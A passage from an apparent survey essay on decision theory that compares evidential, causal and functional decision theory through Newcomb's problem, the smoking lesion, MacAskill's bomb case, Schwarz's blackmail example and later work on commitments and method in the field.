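| Random disposition, given in advance | 501,000 | 500,000 | 11,000 | 990,000 |
| Random act, at the last moment | 501,000 | 500,000 | 501,000 | 500,000 |

For an agent who ignores her desire, EDT recommends the acts that do best in the top row. FDT recommends those that do best in the middle row, and CDT recommends those that do best in the bottom row.

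A one-boxer can object that the bottom row no longer describes Newcomb's problem, because the toss makes the predictor wrong half the time. In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a dialogue between a one-boxer, Erica, and a two-boxer, Chloe, Erica objects in much the same way. Chloe wants to compare how they would do with the same money in front of them, and Erica answers that this means comparing someone predictable with someone who isn't. The objection is reasonable, but a randomised trial of smoking breaks the link between smoking and the lesion in the same way, and few people would consider that a flaw in the trial.

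Chloe eventually decides to count only the money that a choice adds. She regards the million as an inheritance, and inheriting a fortune doesn't make someone a wise investor. If the predictor had paid the million into people's bank accounts the day before, she reasons, leaving the $1,000 behind would add nothing to their wealth.

By this measure, two-boxing earns $1,000 and one-boxing loses $1,000. In another case, a person may take one of two envelopes. Envelope Y always holds $20. Envelope X holds $100 if a predictor who is right 90% of the time predicted that she would take Y, and otherwise it is empty. People who take Y get $20, and people who take X get $10 on average. Chloe would take X, because people who take X pass up only $10 on average, while people who take Y pass up $70 on average. She accepts that this will leave her poorer. She can therefore keep a connection between rationality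 and money only by no longer counting how much money people end up with.

### FDT's claim to earn more

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that agents who follow FDT get more utility than those who follow CDT in Newcomb's problem, more than those who follow EDT in the smoking lesion problem, and more than either in Parfit's hitchhiker. They measure this by the average utility an agent would get if she faced the problem repeatedly. In the smoking lesion problem, this measure favours FDT only if her chance of having the lesion each time is unrelated to how she decides. If we instead compare smokers with non-smokers in the existing population, smokers average 587,000 less utility.

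The claim therefore assumes that agents get their decision rules independently of everything except what computes or models those rules. The exception matters in the prisoners' dilemma with a twin, where FDT's comparison has to change both twins together, since changing only one would make defection the better choice.

A defender of EDT could accept that, when the lesion has nothing to do with which rule people follow, FDT's followers do slightly better than people who refrain from smoking. But an EDT agent who knew that the lesion had nothing to do with her own rule would smoke too. In Neal's population, where the lesion affects which rule people follow, EDT's followers do much better than FDT's if we compare people by the rules they already follow. FDT's followers do better there only if someone assigns the rules at random, and the defender of EDT can say that nobody assigned hers that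 way.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that supporters of every theory would be delighted to learn that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because FDT agents get more of what they want. They think it would be strange if another theory were correct. In Neal's population, though, learning that she follows FDT would be terrible news about her health.

In the hitchhiker and transparent-box problems, the disagreement is about which people count as facing the same choice. People who would leave the $1,000 behind do far better on average if we compare everyone who faces the transparent boxes, but they get $1,000 less than those who take both if we compare only people who see a full box.

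Schwarz argues in *Why ain'cha rich?* that each theory groups people differently. Supporters of FDT count everyone who faces the transparent boxes, whatever they see. Ahmed counts people with the same information, so one-boxers win when box B is opaque but not when it is transparent. Schwarz counts people who share everything outside their control, including what is in the box, so two-boxers win in both cases. He doubts that anyone can justify a grouping without relying on the theory it is meant to support, and concludes that arguments from riches always beg the question.

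### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to what they call fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. Newcomb's problem is fair by this definition. A problem is unfair if a mind reader pays people for following EDT, or for what they would do in some other problem. Yudkowsky and Soares say they haven't been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival.

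Yudkowsky and Soares admit that this definition needs work. Suppose someone has a copy of Fiona, the FDT agent, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on behaviour, but Fiona always receives it, while agents who follow other theories may escape. Yudkowsky and Soares would compare her result with that of a CDT agent facing a copy of himself, but they have no general method for finding such counterpart cases.

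Read strictly, the definition excludes the smoking lesion, as Yudkowsky's earlier class does, even though FDT is supposed to beat EDT in that case. The definition could allow background risks that fall equally on the followers of every rule, but this assumes that having the lesion is independent of which rule a person follows.

Causal decision theorists who complain of unfairness usually mean that people had different opportunities. Newcomb's problem is unfair by that standard, even if the predictor ignores people's reasons.

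### A coin toss with equal opportunities

Wells looked for a problem in which everyone has the same opportunities but EDT and CDT still recommend different choices. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent must take the box, but she can either take it for free or pay $3,000 for it. Given only these details, any sensible theory recommends taking it for free.

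Wells then adds a light. After the coin has landed, a reliable predictor forecasts whether the agent will pay for the box. If the box holds the cheque and the predictor forecasts that she won't pay, it turns the light on. If the box holds the bill and the predictor forecasts that she will pay, it turns the light off. Otherwise, it tosses another coin to decide. The agent can look at the light for free before she chooses, but must pay $2,000 to avoid seeing it.

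Wells calls the EDT agent Eva and the CDT agent Casey. If the predictor is infallible, Eva's options have these values:

| What Eva knows | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take the box for free |
|---|---|---|
| The light is on | 3,000 | 2,667 |
| The light is off | −3,667 | −4,000 |
| Nothing about the light | −2,000 | 1,000 |

If Eva looks, she will pay for the box whatever she sees. When the light is on, for example, the box is certain to hold the cheque if she pays, but there is a one-third chance that it holds the bill if she takes it for free. Paying is still worse overall, because people who pay see the light on a quarter of the time, compared with three-quarters for people who don't.

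Eva can foresee all this. She spends $2,000 to avoid looking, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. Casey looks, takes the box for free whatever she sees, and gains $1,000 on average.

Eva and Casey each have a 50% chance of the cheque, so Wells concludes that Eva does worse because EDT gives her bad advice. Eva would do as well as Casey if she could bind herself to look and then take the box for free. Wells replies that Casey can't bind herself either, so Eva's inability to do so can't explain why she does worse. The reply seems right as a criticism of act-level EDT, but it doesn't affect policy-level EDT, which recommends looking and taking the box for free whether the light is on or off. That policy is worth $1,000, the same as Casey's average.

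Ahmed replied in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020) that Wells hasn't described any one decision problem in which EDT's followers do worse. He derives four problems from the case and argues that EDT's followers do at least as well as CDT's in each, though usually with better opportunities. As Weatherson explains the objection, Eva expects to follow EDT once she has seen the light and Casey expects to follow CDT, so they begin with different evidence about what will happen. Isaacs and Levinstein make the same criticism in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024).

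Weatherson thinks this objection proves too much. In Newcomb's problem, someone who expects to take both boxes is nearly sure that box B is empty, and someone who expects to take only box B is nearly sure that it is full. If such differences in expectation make a comparison unfair, the original argument from riches is unfair too. This is a strong reply to anyone who uses that argument against CDT. But an evidentialist could give up the argument from riches and keep EDT. She could also point out that among people who see the same light, those who pay for the box average $333 more.

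CDT's followers lose money in other cases. Ahmed's paper describes one in which they have the same opportunities as EDT's followers and end up worse off. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a single choice in which following CDT loses money in expectation, and extends it to a series of choices that guarantees a loss.

### Paying to see a red light

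Isaacs and Levinstein published a case against EDT in March 2024 that they consider simpler than Wells's. Kidnappers toss a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails. Before he learns the result, he spends two rounds in a cell where a light flashes red or green. The probability that a flash is red is 90% after tails and 10% after heads. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that any later flash will be red. The kidnappers then erase his memory of the round. John is certain that he always makes the same choice when he sees red. He now sees a red flash and doesn't know which round he is in.

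Under EDT, the prisoner should pay, even though paying does not affect the coin. We can see why by comparing 1,000 prisoners who never pay with 1,000 who always pay.

| | Prisoners facing torture | Red flashes they see | Red flashes the others see | Chance of torture, given a red flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never pay | 500 | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Always pay | 500 | 945 | 145 | 86.7% |

The rigged flashes carry no information about the coin, so if John supposes that he pays, a red flash is a slightly weaker sign of torture. He would give far more than a dollar or two for a 3.3-point drop in the risk, so under EDT he pays.

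This calculation depends on how John should reason when he doesn't know which round it is. Some philosophers think he learns only that he sees red at least once. On that view his risk is about 83.9% whether or not he pays, so he keeps his money. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid this dispute by making one flash bright and the other dim, in a random order, so that John never has the same experience twice. All the major views then support the figures in the table.

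Isaacs and Levinstein wanted a clearer test than Newcomb's problem, because the right answer there is still disputed and FDT also takes one box, though not to manage the news. They say their case needs no strange predictor, only John's ordinary expectation that he will act the same way in the same situation. They also claim advantages over the smoking lesion. The tickle defence doesn't help EDT here, because John's evidence about the other round comes from his actual choice, and no craving could replace that evidence. The correlation also survives if everyone follows EDT, so Yudkowsky and Soares's complaint about the smoking lesion doesn't apply.

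The case also weakens the argument from riches as a defence of EDT. In the smoking lesion, people who refrain are at least observed to be better off. Here, the kidnappers torture payers exactly as often as non-payers, and the payers have less money. Isaacs and Levinstein construct an argument parallel to Ahmed and Price's, with the conclusion that EDT commits John to the foreseeably worse option.

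A defender of EDT could count occasions instead of people. When John sees red, he will be tortured on 86.7% of occasions if he is a payer and 90% if he is not, and Ahmed's standard compares choosers who have the same information. Isaacs and Levinstein answer that payers improve this ratio only by giving themselves bad news more often. They compare John to someone who is glad to learn that she once paid a company to send her false migraine warnings. Each warning is now less worrying, but she will have just as many migraines.

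This case seems the most damaging one against act-level EDT, because paying comes out ahead only if some prisoners are counted twice. Policy-level EDT refuses to pay, because the risk of torture before the first flash is 50% under either policy. Since the coin is fair, John's choice of policy is no evidence about that risk.

### Averages for acts and averages for policies

Policy-level EDT therefore does better than act-level EDT with Wells's light and John's, as it did with the hitchhiker and the termite letter. Another of Weatherson's examples helps show why this record is less impressive than it sounds.

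A chooser sees how a fair coin has landed and then announces "Up" or "Down". A demon can't see the coin but has accurately predicted what she would announce after each result. It hears the announcement and guesses how the coin landed. If the announcement gives it no clue, it guesses at random. The chooser's payoffs are as follows.

| Coin | Announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
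|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, every theory recommends "Up". After tails, an EDT agent says "Down" because she expects 44 from it, compared with an average of 34 from "Up". But this lets the demon work out how the coin landed every time, so she gets only 40 after heads and averages 42 overall. A version of CDT that Gallow defends recommends "Up" after tails as well. The demon then has to guess, and the chooser averages 127, mostly because of the 400 she gets when it guesses wrong after heads.

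If that prize were 50 instead of 400, always saying "Up" would average only 39.5, and the EDT agent would average more. Yet the two theories recommend different choices only after tails, when the size of that prize affects neither recommendation. Weatherson concludes that the comparison measures which theory someone would have been best off adopting at the start, and that supporters of EDT can't coherently use it against CDT.

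Policy-level EDT recommends always saying "Up" when the prize is 400 and saying "Down" after tails when it is 50, so it gets the higher average with both prizes. As in the earlier cases, this is predictable because we calculate the averages from before the toss. If we count only people who have seen tails, "Down" gets 44 and "Up" gets 34, so act-level EDT does better, just as predictably.

A designer can still use payoffs to choose which rule to give an agent, once she has decided when to start counting and how agents get their rules. In the smoking case, "smoke if the desire comes" is the better policy for her to assign, even if the people who choose it for themselves are worse off. But someone who has already seen the coin or the light can agree with all of these averages and still ask why an average that includes people who saw something else should determine what she does now.

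## Whether a good procedure makes the act it requires rational

In the transparent Newcomb problem, following the best policy costs the agent $1,000 that she can see in front of her. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) describes a case in which following the best policy kills her.

### The bomb

An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box holds a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to find out which box she would take, and put a bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right one. The predictor makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion cases, and left a note predicting that the agent would take the right box. The agent is the last person in the universe and nobody will ever predict her choices again, so she has no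 reputation to protect.

Under CDT and act-level EDT, she pays the $100. Under FDT, she takes the left box and dies. If her function returned "left", the simulation would have returned it too, and there would almost certainly be no bomb. Policy-level EDT and Meacham's cohesive decision theory also require her to take the left box.

Suppose that burning to death is as bad as losing $1 billion. Suppose also that the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a bomb, and that the agent takes the left box for free if she finds it empty. Her two policies then have these values in dollars:

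| What she does if she sees a bomb | Value before the prediction | Value after seeing the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Take the left box | −10⁻¹⁵ | −1,000,000,000 |
| Take the right box | −100 | −100 |

Before the prediction, the first policy exposes her to a tiny risk of death and saves her $100 almost every time. If death is as bad as losing *D* dollars and the predictor's error rate is ε, taking the left box is the better policy when

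ε × *D* < 100 × (1 − ε)

If the predictor's error rate is one in a trillion trillion, an FDT agent takes the bomb unless she considers death worse than losing about 10²⁶ dollars. With the 99% accuracy of the usual Newcomb predictor, she takes it only if she values her life at less than $9,900, so an ordinary good predictor wouldn't lead her to take it. If she values her life at $1 billion, she takes it only if the predictor errs less than about once in ten million cases.

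She also has to be extremely sure of the story. If she thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that somebody had planted a bomb regardless of her choice, the policy of taking the left box would cost her about $1,000 on average, so she would pay the $100 instead. Nobody could be that sure of such a story, but MacAskill can stipulate that she is, as other authors stipulate infallible predictors.

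MacAskill's objection rests on a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain of the state of the world and the payoff of each act, she should choose the act with the highest payoff. She doesn't need expected utility theory, because nothing is uncertain. MacAskill thinks every plausible decision theory must respect this principle and says that a version for near-certainty would work just as well.

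The principle also implies that someone who has reached the city in Parfit's hitchhiker should not pay the driver, and that someone who sees the million should take both transparent boxes. Defenders of FDT had therefore rejected the principle before the bomb case appeared. The bomb case makes that rejection much harder to accept, though it doesn't show that their position is inconsistent.

### Which probabilities should count

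Demski replied in the comments on MacAskill's essay that the best policy is the one with the highest expected utility before the agent has observed anything, according to the probabilities that define the problem. The description of Bomb includes an error rate, which implies that things could have gone differently, and Demski thinks an evaluation has to include those other possibilities. By that standard, taking the left box is plainly the better policy.

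One could compare the agent to a gambler who accepted excellent odds and lost. Losing doesn't make the bet foolish, so the comparison supports having had the policy. But it doesn't settle whether the agent should carry the policy out, because the agent in front of the bomb can still take the other box, whereas the gambler can't take her stake back after the roll.

MacAskill objects that judging choices by earlier probabilities gives silly advice. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, then tried both and found that she prefers hummus. Judged by her earlier beliefs, avocado seems better. Demski answers that a policy can respond to what she learns. "Choose whichever I turn out to like" was better than "always choose avocado" even by her earlier beliefs, so she should have hummus. Demski is right. Updating and following the best earlier policy lead to the same lunch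 because nothing else depends on her policy. The dispute is about cases like the bomb, where the two methods lead to different choices because the predictor's forecast depends on the agent's policy.

Demski also thinks anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a way of predictably putting agents into it, and should judge the agents by how they do across that whole process. Very few agents who would take the left box ever see a bomb there. Suppose that before looking, an agent thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that she would take the right box if she saw a bomb. Once she sees one, the odds that she will take the right box are about 10¹⁸ to 1. An agent committed to FDT should therefore conclude that she is about to abandon it, or that somebody has misled her about the predictor. Her situation is very strange, but that doesn't settle which box she should take.

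Another commenter noticed that the original story also doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If the simulation saw an empty left box, it would have taken that box, so the real bomb must be a mistake. In that case the predictor never modelled what the agent does when she sees a bomb, and FDT lets her pay the $100. The conflict arises only if the simulation also saw a bomb. Then the agent might herself be the simulation, and by taking the left box she might save the real person $100. But this gives her no reason to take it if she cares only about what happens to herself, and not about the person she is a copy of.

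### Paying one dollar to a blackmailer

Schwarz had made a similar complaint in 2018 with a less violent example. A man has done something that would ruin him if it became public, and he can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is very good, though not perfect, at predicting who will pay. The man knows he will never be in such a situation again. FDT advises him to refuse, because people who would refuse rarely receive threats. Schwarz calls this advice insane because the man has already received the threat, so "not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

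A reader of Schwarz's post reported a reply from LessWrong that the man can't assume he is real. On this view, he might be merely a hypothetical person in the blackmailer's reasoning, depending on whether he would pay. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. This seems right when the blackmailer only thinks about what her victim would do, but it is less obvious when a predictor runs a detailed simulation, for the reason Neal gave about nearly perfect predictors.

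Schwarz's example Procreation is harder for FDT to accommodate. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He thinks his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose that a childless life is worth 50 to him, a miserable life with children 10, and never existing 0. Let *q* be the probability that his father ran the same function. Then

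V(no children) = 50 × (1 − *q*)

V(children) = 10

If *q* is above 0.8, FDT requires him to have children, even though he already exists and will go on existing whatever he does. A commenter argued that the case fails if every ancestor followed FDT, because the first would have had no such reason to have children. Schwarz replied that the case requires only a good chance that the father used FDT. In Bomb, an earlier version of the agent would have wanted the policy. In Procreation, the supposed benefit comes from a decision made before the man was born, so he can't say he is carrying out a plan that once served him.

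Schwarz agrees that being someone who refuses blackmail can be beneficial, but he would get this result by changing what the agent wants. A CDT agent refuses if he is proud and would rather expose the blackmailer than submit. If two prisoners each care as much about the other's sentence as about their own, silence is never worse than confessing and sometimes better, so they stay silent under CDT. This approach works in many real situations. It doesn't make a CDT agent take only one box in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, though Schwarz thinks such cases hardly ever arise.

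### When another process runs one's function

FDT's advice about the bomb depends entirely on the simulation having run the agent's function. An online defence of FDT, *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025), assumes that the agent and the predictor both depend on the agent's decision procedure. MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about when this is true.

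Two calculators could work in the same way, except that the second, which comes from a foreign country, shows a minus sign exactly when the first doesn't. If people there use the minus sign as we do, their calculator finds the sum and then reverses its sign. If they use it to mark positive numbers, both calculators run the same algorithm and only the notation differs. MacAskill thinks nothing about the machines themselves settles which description is correct. Whether the predictor's machine ran the agent's function, and therefore what FDT advises, would then depend on how somebody chose to interpret the machine's output.

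A defender can reply that this example is harmless. Under either interpretation, someone who knows what one calculator shows can work out what the other shows. A simulation that prints 0 for the left box and 1 for the right is just as informative about the agent as one that prints words.

MacAskill also raises a more troublesome objection. On most accounts of computation, a physical process runs an algorithm if some mapping connects its states with the algorithm's steps, and a great many such mappings exist. Under one of them, part of the American economy might match the agent's function. When she supposes that her function returns something else, she would then have to suppose that the economy changes too. A defender could exclude mappings that nobody could write down without already knowing what the economy was going to do. That restriction seems sensible, but FDT's published definition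 doesn't include it. Demski answers that other theories have related problems. For example, an EDT agent that is a computer program may be able to prove what it will do, and its conditional probabilities then break down.

MacAskill also argues that FDT has to draw a sharp line where there isn't one. Suppose a physical condition makes people take one box and also causes money to appear in the box. FDT ignores this correlation, as it ignores the lesion. Now suppose a person inspects the condition and puts the money in the box. MacAskill expects FDT to recommend taking one box, because she is making a prediction, and asks how clever she has to be before FDT's advice changes.

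The presence of a person needn't change FDT's advice. If the person only reads off a condition that the agent's function doesn't affect, she is like the predictor who reads a gene, and the agent takes both boxes. For predictors between reading a gene and modelling a decision, the agent can estimate the probability that the forecast depends on her function. Her choice switches when this probability reaches 0.1%, as it did with the share of people in the predictor's data who ran her function. The values of her options change gradually, but choices often switch abruptly when one option overtakes another. The agent needs some way to estimate the probability, and neither side provides one.

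### Good acts and good ways of choosing

MacAskill thinks much of the disagreement comes from using the same word to judge different things. In chess, whoever checkmates the opponent's king wins, but a player who thought only about checkmate would play badly. She does better with rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early. The rule that defines winning is a standard of success, and her rules of thumb are a procedure for achieving it. Similarly, a utilitarian may think that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being and still advise people to keep their promises without calculating.

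CDT and EDT are meant to be standards for judging acts. Yudkowsky and Soares often defend FDT by how much utility its followers get over time, which is a way to judge a procedure. If FDT is a theory of which procedure to have, it doesn't compete with CDT and EDT. MacAskill doubts that it would be the best procedure even then. The best procedure depends on the world, and nobody should follow FDT where people burn its followers at the stake. Since no brain could carry out any of these theories constantly, the best procedure for a person would mostly be rough habits.

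MacAskill applies this to which theory one would want one's child to follow. If she might have a gene that causes cancer, he would hope that she followed EDT, and if he knew that she didn't have it, he would hope that she followed CDT. The first hope makes sense only if following EDT is a sign of good health. It is also a poor guide to what to teach her, because teaching her EDT wouldn't remove the gene. Likewise, a parent can be glad to learn that a child refrains from smoking without having any reason to make her refrain.

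MacAskill prefers a view he calls global CDT, which uses causal expected utility to judge acts, characters, rules and anything else one might evaluate. On this view, someone facing the bomb should take the right box. But if the predictor hasn't yet examined her, and she can change what sort of person she is, she should become someone who would take the left box. The two choices happen at different times and have different effects, so global CDT can give different answers without contradicting itself. However, it implies that the best character to have may lead a person to act wrongly.

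In *The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, Kendiukhov (2026) separates two questions that people discussing FDT tend to conflate. The first is what an agent should suppose when she considers an option, and EDT, CDT and FDT differ on this. The second is how choices made at different times should fit together. McClennen's resolute chooser and an updateless agent may take the same box for different reasons, because only the resolute chooser needs to have made a plan.

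Some philosophers would require the answer to be the same at both times. Kendiukhov discusses Weatherson's Single Choice Principle, which applies when an agent has only one real choice to make. On this principle, what she should decide in advance to do if she reaches a certain point must be what she should do when she gets there. In the bomb case, this would rule out endorsing "left" beforehand and "right" afterwards.

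Kendiukhov thinks one can reasonably reject the principle that plans and acts must agree. An agent choosing a plan evaluates a whole gamble, including branches she will never reach, but when she acts she is choosing within a single branch. Weatherson accepts that breaking the principle doesn't expose anyone to a sure loss, so the principle needs some other argument. Demski argued that a person's decisions serve a shared purpose, but someone who now cares only about the branch she is in can reject this argument.

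### FDT as a promise

Even if a good procedure doesn't make the act rational, one might still have a reason to stand by the procedure. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (July 2026), Schmied turns the idea of cooperating with one's past self into a single general promise to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Nearly everyone agrees that it is worth committing in advance to refuse a blackmailer who could foresee the refusal, and the promise extends this to every such case. Someone who has made this "great commitment" pays the driver who rescued her, even though she thinks paying is irrational when considered purely as a decision.

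Schmied tests the idea on a revised version of Bomb. The right box holds a glitter bomb that will take hours to clean up, and the predictor forecasts what the agent would do if she saw the real bomb. The agent is terrified, but she works out that her past self would have accepted a tiny risk of death to avoid the cleaning, and she takes the left box out of loyalty to that self. Schmied compares this with getting up early because one decided to the night before. Schmied grants that whether anyone could be so loyal at the cost of her life is a question for psychology.

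The promise doesn't determine how the past self should have compared the possible commitments. She might have asked which would be the best news, as under EDT, or which would have the best effects, as under CDT. Schmied treats this as a separate choice, so an agent must decide both whether to act from the earlier standpoint and whether to reason from evidence or causes in doing so.

This reading has the advantage of explaining why someone might do what FDT recommends without believing that she affects the past, that she is an algorithm, or that burning to death is the rational choice. It also lets Schmied's committed agent and MacAskill agree about the act while disagreeing about whether to perform it. Schmied thinks global CDT gives up too much, because an agent may meet a situation that none of her existing dispositions cover. Suppose the mugger in counterfactual mugging uses an arithmetical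 fact instead of a coin, and the agent already knows the fact when she hears of the game. The other result was never possible, so if she now compares dispositions by their causal effects, she gives that result no weight. If she has made the general promise, she can still ask what she would have agreed to before she knew the fact.

But the promise can't give everyone the reason that FDT is supposed to provide. A person who faces the bomb without having made the promise has none to keep, yet FDT still requires her to take the left box. And a CDT agent who makes the promise today has no causal reason to extend it to predictors who examined her yesterday, which is how Son-of-CDT arises. Schmied answers that nobody has been predicting human beings closely enough for this to matter. That is probably true, but it is a fact about our circumstances, while Yudkowsky and Soares offer FDT as a theory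 of what it is rational to do.

Schmied doesn't think the promise is a complete account either, and admits in a footnote to the post that the reading "ultimately fails" because nobody can avoid metaphysics. Showing that taking the left box is correct, and not merely loyal, requires claims about other possible realities or about what a person is. In *Decision theory and metaphysics*, the introduction to a series that includes the post, Schmied announces a defence of such claims. Soares makes a claim of this kind in *Notes on "Can you control the past"* (2022). He denies that he can personally control the past but thinks his decision procedure can control what comes after each place where it runs, including inside a predictor.

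Wei Dai objected in the comments for a different reason. The promise implies that people should sometimes force their future selves to be irrational, and Dai didn't want to accept this before ruling out a theory on which people should always do what is rational. Schmied suggested that rationality might have two parts, one for decisions and one for commitments. This avoids the awkward wording, but an agent in front of the bomb would still need to know which part to follow.

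### A resolution not to smoke

Suppose an EDT agent resolved long ago never to smoke. Now she feels the desire to smoke, and she knows her own mind well enough that, given this desire, smoking would be no further evidence that she has the lesion. If a device enforced her resolution, she would have nothing to decide, so suppose she can still break the resolution.

Under both act-level EDT and CDT, she should then smoke, as in the tickle defence. Whether she has any reason to keep her resolution depends on why she made it.

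She may have made a mistake in resolving not to smoke. If her choice of policy was no evidence about whether she had the lesion, "smoke if the desire comes" was the better policy all along. A promise to do what it would have been good to commit to therefore never required her to refrain, and she can abandon her resolution without breaking that promise.

Her resolution may also have been correct under policy-level EDT. Suppose 50.1% of people who resolve to smoke if the desire comes go on to feel it, compared with 49.9% of those who resolve never to smoke. The desire makes the lesion 60 percentage points more likely, so resolving to smoke raises the expected risk of cancer by nearly 0.12 points, an expected loss of 1,176. The extra pleasure is worth 501. Before any desire came, resolving never to smoke was therefore better news by 675.

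Once she feels the desire, she can no longer get the good news she hoped for, that she is someone who would never feel it. Policy-level EDT still requires her to refrain, because it ranks the policies by the probabilities she had before she felt the desire.

| Rule | Would she have resolved never to smoke? | What she does when the desire comes |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | No | Smoke |
| Act-level EDT | Yes, with these figures | Smoke |
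| Policy-level EDT | Yes, with these figures | Refrain |
| FDT | No | Smoke |

As in the bomb case, she would be keeping to a policy after its advantage has disappeared. But being disposed to take the left box gives the predictor a reason to leave the bomb out, whereas resolving never to smoke doesn't affect whether she has the lesion. If we gave the same people the opposite resolution, just as many of them would have the lesion, and those who felt the desire would also have the pleasure of smoking. Gauthier's test gives the same result, because the resolution hasn't made her life go better than it would have gone without it.

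The felt desire is therefore a good reason to break this resolution, although a felt desire to keep her money would be a bad reason for an agent to break her promise to pay the driver. Someone can think that people should keep useful commitments and still want to smoke, provided she judges a commitment's usefulness only by what depends on it. If she counts a commitment as useful because it was good news, she may keep to a plan that never benefited her. The choice between evidential and causal reasoning, which Schmied leaves open, therefore matters a great deal here.

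### Starting from reasons instead of verdicts

Much of this dispute begins with people's reactions to particular cases. In *How to not do decision theory backwards* (March 2026), Anthony DiGiovanni argues that such reactions can't justify a theory. Judging that one should take the right box means judging that there are sufficient reasons to take it. Any justification has to come from those reasons, and a stronger feeling doesn't add to them.

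DiGiovanni illustrates this with a friend who plays an unfamiliar dice game at a casino. The friend can't work out the odds but feels strongly that playing is right, and so concludes that winning must be likely. This is clearly backwards. DiGiovanni thinks philosophers do something similar when they choose a decision theory because it implies that they should smoke, or cooperate with a twin. Reflective equilibrium, the method of testing principles and verdicts against each other until they agree, doesn't help if the verdicts still count as evidence in their own right.

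DiGiovanni accepts that a strong reaction could be a sign of reasons we can't yet put into words, but sees little evidence that it reliably is. A chess player finds out whether her hunches win games, but nobody gets similar feedback on hunches about Newcomb's problem.

This means that the horror of burning to death does not count against FDT, and neither does Schwarz's word "insane". The critics' reasons largely still hold. DiGiovanni's own example of a reason that needs no further support is that one should prefer an act that would certainly have better consequences, which is very close to Guaranteed Payoffs. Schwarz also gives a reason when he remarks that the victim can no longer avoid the threat, because that makes refusing pointless.

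FDT's supporters can't defend their theory by pointing to its attractive answers across many cases. They need an independent reason to think that an agent should choose as if setting the output of an algorithm. DiGiovanni quotes Levinstein and Soares's suggestion that you should think of yourself as an algorithm, and objects that they defend it mainly by the verdicts it produces. DiGiovanni responds that people seem to be human beings, and that whether they are also algorithms should be settled before deciding which boxes to take in Newcomb-style problems.

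EDT's opponents also can't use the fact that almost everyone would smoke as an argument against it. They can still object that EDT recommends managing the news, but DiGiovanni points out that this objection may apply equally to cooperating with a twin on the grounds that one's own choice guarantees the twin's. Someone who can't explain why that guarantee matters without appealing to good news may have to accept EDT, including its verdict on smoking.

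DiGiovanni mentions some arguments that do start from reasons. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued in 2012 that a rational person facing Newcomb's boxes has been committed to taking one box all along, even if she has never thought about it, and that deliberating only reveals that commitment. Her earlier commitment influenced the prediction, so CDT itself recommends one box. Spohn admitted that it sounds strange to be committed to something you have never considered, but his argument doesn't depend on anyone's feeling that one-boxing is right.

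The method is harder to apply than DiGiovanni suggests, because the line between a reason and a general verdict isn't always clear. Guaranteed Payoffs gives a reason to choose an act, namely that it is certain to have a better outcome. But it is also a general verdict about a large class of cases, and someone who already pays the driver will think it assumes the answer. Demski's rule of judging policies by the earlier probabilities is likewise both a reason and a general verdict.

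DiGiovanni is also wary of requiring an agent's choices to form a tidy pattern over time, since breaking the pattern doesn't show what is wrong with any one choice. This counts against criticising an act only because an earlier self would have paid to prevent it. But DiGiovanni does allow for commitments. An agent who would otherwise lose money through a series of choices can add a commitment to her existing theory instead of adopting a new one, and her present beliefs and values give her a reason to do so. An EDT agent could therefore protect herself and remain an EDT agent. She would have a reason to make the commitment, but she would still need a reason to keep it if doing so later left her worse off.
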